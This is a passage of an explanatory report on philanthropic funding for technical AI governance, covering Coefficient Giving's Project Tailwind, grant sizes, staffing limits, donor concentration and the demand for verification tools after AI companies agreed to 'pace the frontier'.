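| Router software to detect and block theft of model weights | Late 2025 | Yes (security) |
| Technology to verify international AI agreements | Both | Yes (verification) |
| Better tracking and reporting of AI incidents | Late 2025 | Yes (ecosystem monitoring) |
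| Tools to detect dangerous AI behaviour in real use | Late 2025 | Probably (assessment) |
| More specialised outside auditors | May 2026 | Partly: their methods and tools |
| Better monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before answering | May 2026 | Only if outsiders rely on it |
| A credible scorecard of AI companies | May 2026 | Only if it needs new measurements |
| Better model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how a model should behave | Late 2025 | Mostly no |
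| Ways for companies and countries to defuse a crisis | Late 2025 | Mostly no |
| Policy work in neglected countries | Late 2025 | No |

Confidential computing environments are secure enclaves like those in which OpenMined's partners tested a Google model. Coefficient Giving wanted confidential computing software that would cover nearly everything from training a model to answering its users. Partial coverage is much less useful because a thief needs only one unprotected copy of the model's weights. The same software could help inspectors, because enclaves can attest to the code they are running.

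The item on routers, which direct traffic between networks, overlaps with work others had already started. Longview Philanthropy had offered money for devices that limit outgoing data, and Jacob Lagerros had announced a demonstration of his traffic filter in October 2025. Coefficient Giving complained that most of the activities it wanted had no significant project behind them, let alone several, so it may have thought one young company was not enough.

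Other funders have described their priorities more briefly. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn wants certification of data centres, speed limits on AI, off-switches and hardware-level controls, all of which would need technical tools. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience team focuses on biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people, so someone seeking its funding for a governance tool would have to present the tool as work in one of those areas.

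Astralis Foundation has since opened a call to address one gap. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. Applications closed on 23 October, and Astralis aimed to decide within eight weeks, by about 18 December.

Much of that work will be policy research, but two of the roles Astralis suggests for these countries need engineers: testing models independently, and acting as neutral parties when rivals want to verify an agreement. For example, the US and China might each distrust the other's servers to check chip locations, but accept servers in a third country.

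### Why does Coefficient Giving recruit founders?

To create an organisation, Coefficient Giving's staff work out what it should do, search for someone who could run it, and then persuade that person to take the money. An application already includes a plan and someone to carry it out, so it takes far less staff time per dollar granted.

Funders are short of staff time. Coefficient Giving expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. A former member of its governance team estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world were investigating AI safety grants full time. If funders give $1.85 billion in 2026, that comes to $31 million to $62 million per person. A grantmaker who spends months finding one founder therefore delays a lot of other funding.

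Funders are adding staff more slowly than their budgets are growing. According to Manifund's August 2026 edition, 11 funders had about 109 staff working on AI safety. By November, the same funders, counting the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, had about 126, a rise of 16%. Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its May hiring round because too few people had applied, and said it often hired fewer people than it had planned.

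Coefficient Giving has also sped up ordinary grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and staff approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Quick approval helps most when a capable founder has already come forward.

A part-time grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that staff time was the limit. He named five organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that his fund's temporary staff move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. The head of Coefficient Giving's governance team said a good organisation might still lack money because it wanted other donors, because its extra plans fell below the funder's standard, or because staff had not had time to review it again since its last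 grant. He added that the new staff would spend much of their time on strategy and finding founders, which he thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund hardly did.

The objection is stronger for auditing than for chips. METR and Apollo Research already test models for AI companies, so a larger grant could expand the supply of outside evaluators fairly quickly. No comparable organisation builds hardware for verifying treaties, so a funder may have to help create one.

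The former governance grantmaker also said that the team regularly rejected or delayed proposals that might have deserved funding because nobody had time to assess them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that good applications don't arrive, unless most of the good ones were on subjects that already had plenty of applicants. Coefficient Giving could settle the question by publishing the number of applications it received on each subject.

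Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at the same funder when it was still Open Philanthropy, wrote earlier that it had too few grantmakers. He also wrote that staff who looked for missed opportunities found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. Spending on technical safety then more than tripled in 2025, which suggests that a shortage of ready projects can ease within a year or two.

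### What does Project Tailwind offer?

Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's public call for founders, includes paid scouts, a bounty for successful referrals and pitch days. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three grant sizes. The last column of the table shows how much work each could fund at $250,000 per engineer-year, the rate used earlier to assess the FlexHEG grants.

| Stage | Sum | Length | Purpose | Engineer-years |
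|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Test an idea and build a team | 0.8 to 8 |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch and expand an organisation | 8 to 80 |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Not stated | Expand a proven organisation, or start one with an exceptional team | 80 to 800 or more |

At that rate, Petrie and Aarne's minimum estimate for the main FlexHEG projects is $13 million, so one large seed grant could pay for work that the FlexHEG round could not. The grant would also have to cover combining the parts, and buying and destroying AI chips for tests.

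Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* has a governance component, but its size is hard to measure. *Project Tailwind* argues that any industry whose failures can cause serious harm needs its own safety institutions, such as certification authorities and incident investigators in aviation or independent auditors in finance. Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders who have built complex hardware or security-critical systems, or worked in auditing. But the stated goal is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* describes the offer as money for technical AI safety and its surrounding infrastructure. Tailwind is therefore best described as partly a governance program, and the share that goes to governance will depend on who applies.

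Coefficient Giving lists initiatives it would like to see but also accepts other ideas and proposals for new teams inside existing organisations. Pre-seed applicants do not need a legal entity. Companies can apply if they are public-benefit corporations, which can pursue a social purpose alongside profit under US law, but the funder warns that these grants take longer. These terms are more welcoming to engineers in industry than those of the AI governance call.

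Coefficient Giving could lose some of these people at the first stage. It does not expect to answer every submission, and it automatically filters out those unrelated to catastrophic AI risk and those its systems identify as AI-written. A chip designer who has never written a grant application and asks a chatbot to improve the wording could be filtered out before anyone reads the idea.

### Would bigger and longer grants find the engineers?

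Few people can make a chip tamper-resistant, and many of them already have well-paid jobs at chipmakers or security companies. Some still applied to the FlexHEG round. The round produced no finished device, which could be due to a shortage of money as much as a shortage of skill, because no team received enough to pay the engineers a whole device would need.

Grant length also matters, because chipmakers can take years to add a new security feature to all their leading designs, while a pre-seed grant lasts at most 18 months. An engineer can test a new enclosure on an existing chip in that time, but leaving a permanent job to do so is risky. Coefficient Giving says teams can apply for seed money after as little as three months if their first tests go well, and that it wants founders to offer salaries that can attract top talent. It calls talent the most important constraint and pay "usually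 a solvable problem".

Tailwind's sums address the problem of size well, but renewal remains uncertain. Coefficient Giving makes longer commitments to organisations it knows, such as its three-year renewal for Epoch AI, but an untested hardware team would have to prove itself before receiving one.

### Is there room for a small first grant?

Tailwind drops much of the AI governance call's caution about new organisations, but its smallest grant is $200,000, which is more than some people need to find out whether an idea is worth pursuing.

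According to Manifund's figures for 2025, Coefficient Giving made 226 public AI grants worth about $400 million, an average of $1.8 million, while Manifund made 234 grants worth $6 million, an average of about $26,000. Large funders have a sensible reason to avoid small grants, since checking a $30,000 project may take nearly as long as checking a $1 million one. But in April 2026 *We're building grantmaking.ai* described many small, early projects that fall below the large funders' thresholds or outside their networks. Their founders fill in similar forms for several funders, and outsiders can't tell which projects already have enough money and which need $30,000 to last another three months.

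EA Funds, which manages several charitable funds, is trying to fill this gap with the Transformative AI Fund. It argues that good organisations are scarce because most people would have to give up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising to try to start one, and that a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a trial goes ahead. Grants will typically be less than $150,000, and the fund started with about $1 million, enough for six or seven grants at that level.

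Its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million from 2017, or about $43,000 each. An average grant would employ an engineer for two months at $250,000 a year. Grants of this size can pay for the design of a protocol or a software test, but a secure enclosure needs materials, equipment and several specialists. Small funders can therefore support verification software more easily than hardware, where the first useful grant may be as large as Tailwind's minimum.

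Judging applicants by their reputation raises the bar further. *What's wrong with grantmaking* gives examples of questions a grantmaker asks, such as how competent the applicant is, what their references say and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. These questions are reasonable, but a grantmaker who knows nobody in hardware security will struggle to interpret the answers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's four recommenders did fund people in that field, so the problem can be overcome.

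### Who would pay an independent auditor?

Grants can fund auditor training and the development of audit methods, but auditors also need companies to give them access. When Miles Brundage launched his audit institute, AVERI, in January 2026, he told Fortune that AI companies were working out the norms for themselves and that "there's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts". AVERI is trying to establish auditing standards, and Brundage and more than 30 co-authors published a framework for auditing the leading developers.

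Tailwind's comparisons with aviation and finance leave out the legal requirements that create demand. Listed companies hire financial auditors largely because the law requires audited accounts, and aircraft makers cannot sell an uncertified airliner. Philanthropists could pay an AI auditor for years without creating a similar legal duty. They can help indirectly, because lawmakers are unlikely to require an audit that nobody knows how to perform. The lack of customers probably explains the shortage of auditors better than the shortage of tools to prevent model theft, which developers have their own reasons to buy.

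### What if a few donors share the same view?

Coefficient Giving accounted for about 72% of the AI safety giving that Manifund counted for 2025. Its expected share for 2026 is 54%, but some of the remaining money also comes from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's budget. He funded part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and he and Jaan Tallinn each funded part of Lightcone Commons.

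In September 2026 TNW, a technology news site, argued that independent scrutiny of frontier AI was "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that funding for it would rise and fall with the companies' share prices. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have a lot of money in AI. He asked several people how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One reported getting an estimate of 10% from an AI model and thought the real chance was, if anything, higher. Another suggested that safety funding would matter much less if that happened.

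If Coefficient Giving's AI spending fell by the same 80%, the $1 billion it expected to commit in 2026 would become $200 million, still more than the $168 million it committed in 2024. The field would survive, but a hardware team halfway through a four-year project might not. Multi-year grants that the funder has already committed would reduce the harm.

Donors also influence which gaps appear on the lists. Reuel and Bucknall's grid includes the environmental costs of AI, the privacy of training data and fair access to public computing power. None of these appears on either of Coefficient Giving's lists, and Tailwind filters out proposals that are not directly about catastrophic risk. Government research agencies or the Hewlett Foundation may be better options for people who want to fill those gaps.

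Staff who move between funders may spread the same assumptions. The head of the Transformative AI Fund previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis, and one of Coefficient Giving's governance grantmakers moved to Astralis in 2026. Another critic counted four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on the main grantmaking teams, and argued that this made the teams more comfortable funding research than advocacy. If that is right, people who build devices could also be at a disadvantage, because their best work may never appear in a paper.

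Leicht made a similar criticism of Washington in *The Flood* in July 2026. He wrote that a handful of advocacy organisations with a narrow set of tactics dominate AI safety policy there and have every incentive to protect their position. He expects newly rich AI employees to find few other places to donate. His argument is about political influence, but a donor who wanted to fund chip verification would also find few established organisations.

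Coefficient Giving replies, in part, that more donors are coming and that organisations must grow now to use the new money well. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. It estimated the pledges at a total of $37.8 billion, based on the company's February 2026 valuation. Anthropic has since gone public, so some of this money may soon be available.

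New donors would reduce the dependence on Moskovitz but might not bring a different view of risk. Many people at Anthropic have ties to effective altruism, the movement that also shaped Coefficient Giving. A gift from an Anthropic founder to an auditor of Anthropic would also need stronger safeguards than one from Moskovitz.

### Should funders wait for ideas or go looking?

Coefficient Giving closed its AI governance call in January 2026 to free staff for active grantmaking, and Manifund says most of its grants now come from its own research. EA Funds took the opposite approach when it launched the Transformative AI Fund, which it plans to keep open to applications at all times. It accepts that starting from a funder's idea works well for needs the funder already knows about, but expects a meaningful share of its best grants to be for things it would not have thought to ask for. It also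 plans to publish quarterly reports on what it funded and why.

In a comment on the newsletter The Counterfactual, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker defended its approach. She wrote that its teams have, or are developing, an account of how AI safety could succeed, and use it to identify which organisations are essential to the field. This helps with technical AI governance because its parts depend on each other. For example, a treaty inspector would need a secure chip, a way to read its records and an agreed test for cheating, but an open call might attract three proposals for the chip and none for the rest.

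Funding is limited by what a small staff has had time to learn. The former governance grantmaker said that even a week spent on a subject the team had never properly examined could turn up exciting opportunities. A gap in chip security could therefore persist simply because nobody on the staff had spent a week on it.

A detailed call for proposals lets a funder's staff decide and explain what is missing, while people they don't know can still apply. Open Philanthropy issued one for technical safety in 2025, but no funder appears to have done so across technical AI governance. The FlexHEG and Longview Philanthropy calls were detailed but covered only hardware. Engineers working on proofs of training data, trustworthy incident records or auditors' access to models have had much less guidance about what a funder would pay for.

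### Has demand changed since July 2026?

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking for tools to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. By September, according to Astral Codex Ten, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had agreed to "pace the frontier", and some employees were organising across companies to hold them to it.

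A promise to slow down is only useful to a competitor who can check it. The competitor would need to know roughly how much computing power a company uses to develop new models, and how much of that work AI agents do without people. Power sensors that distinguish training from inference could help measure the computing power. Measuring the agents' share is harder because an agent writing code for the company's next model looks almost the same from outside as one writing code for a customer. An inspector would probably need trustworthy logs of what each agent did and for whom.

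Several funders have offered money that could pay for parts of this:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund's prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies is the closest match. Tallinn's stated priorities also include speed limits on AI.
- Project Tailwind could fund a team building verification technology, which Coefficient Giving had named as a gap before the letter appeared.
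- Astralis's call could support a neutral country that wanted to check an agreement.
- The extra £120 million in the UK's October Budget will support testing and research at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which could include such tools.

All of these programs have purposes beyond pacing AI development, so their size does not show how much money will go to it. Tailwind's seed grants could cover the engineering, and the inspection prize gives companies a reason to cooperate.

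The companies' agreement could also create customers for auditors and verification engineers, who have lacked them. A developer has little reason to buy a device that might expose its own cheating but good reason to want one at a rival, so if two companies agreed to install the same device, each would be paying to check the other.
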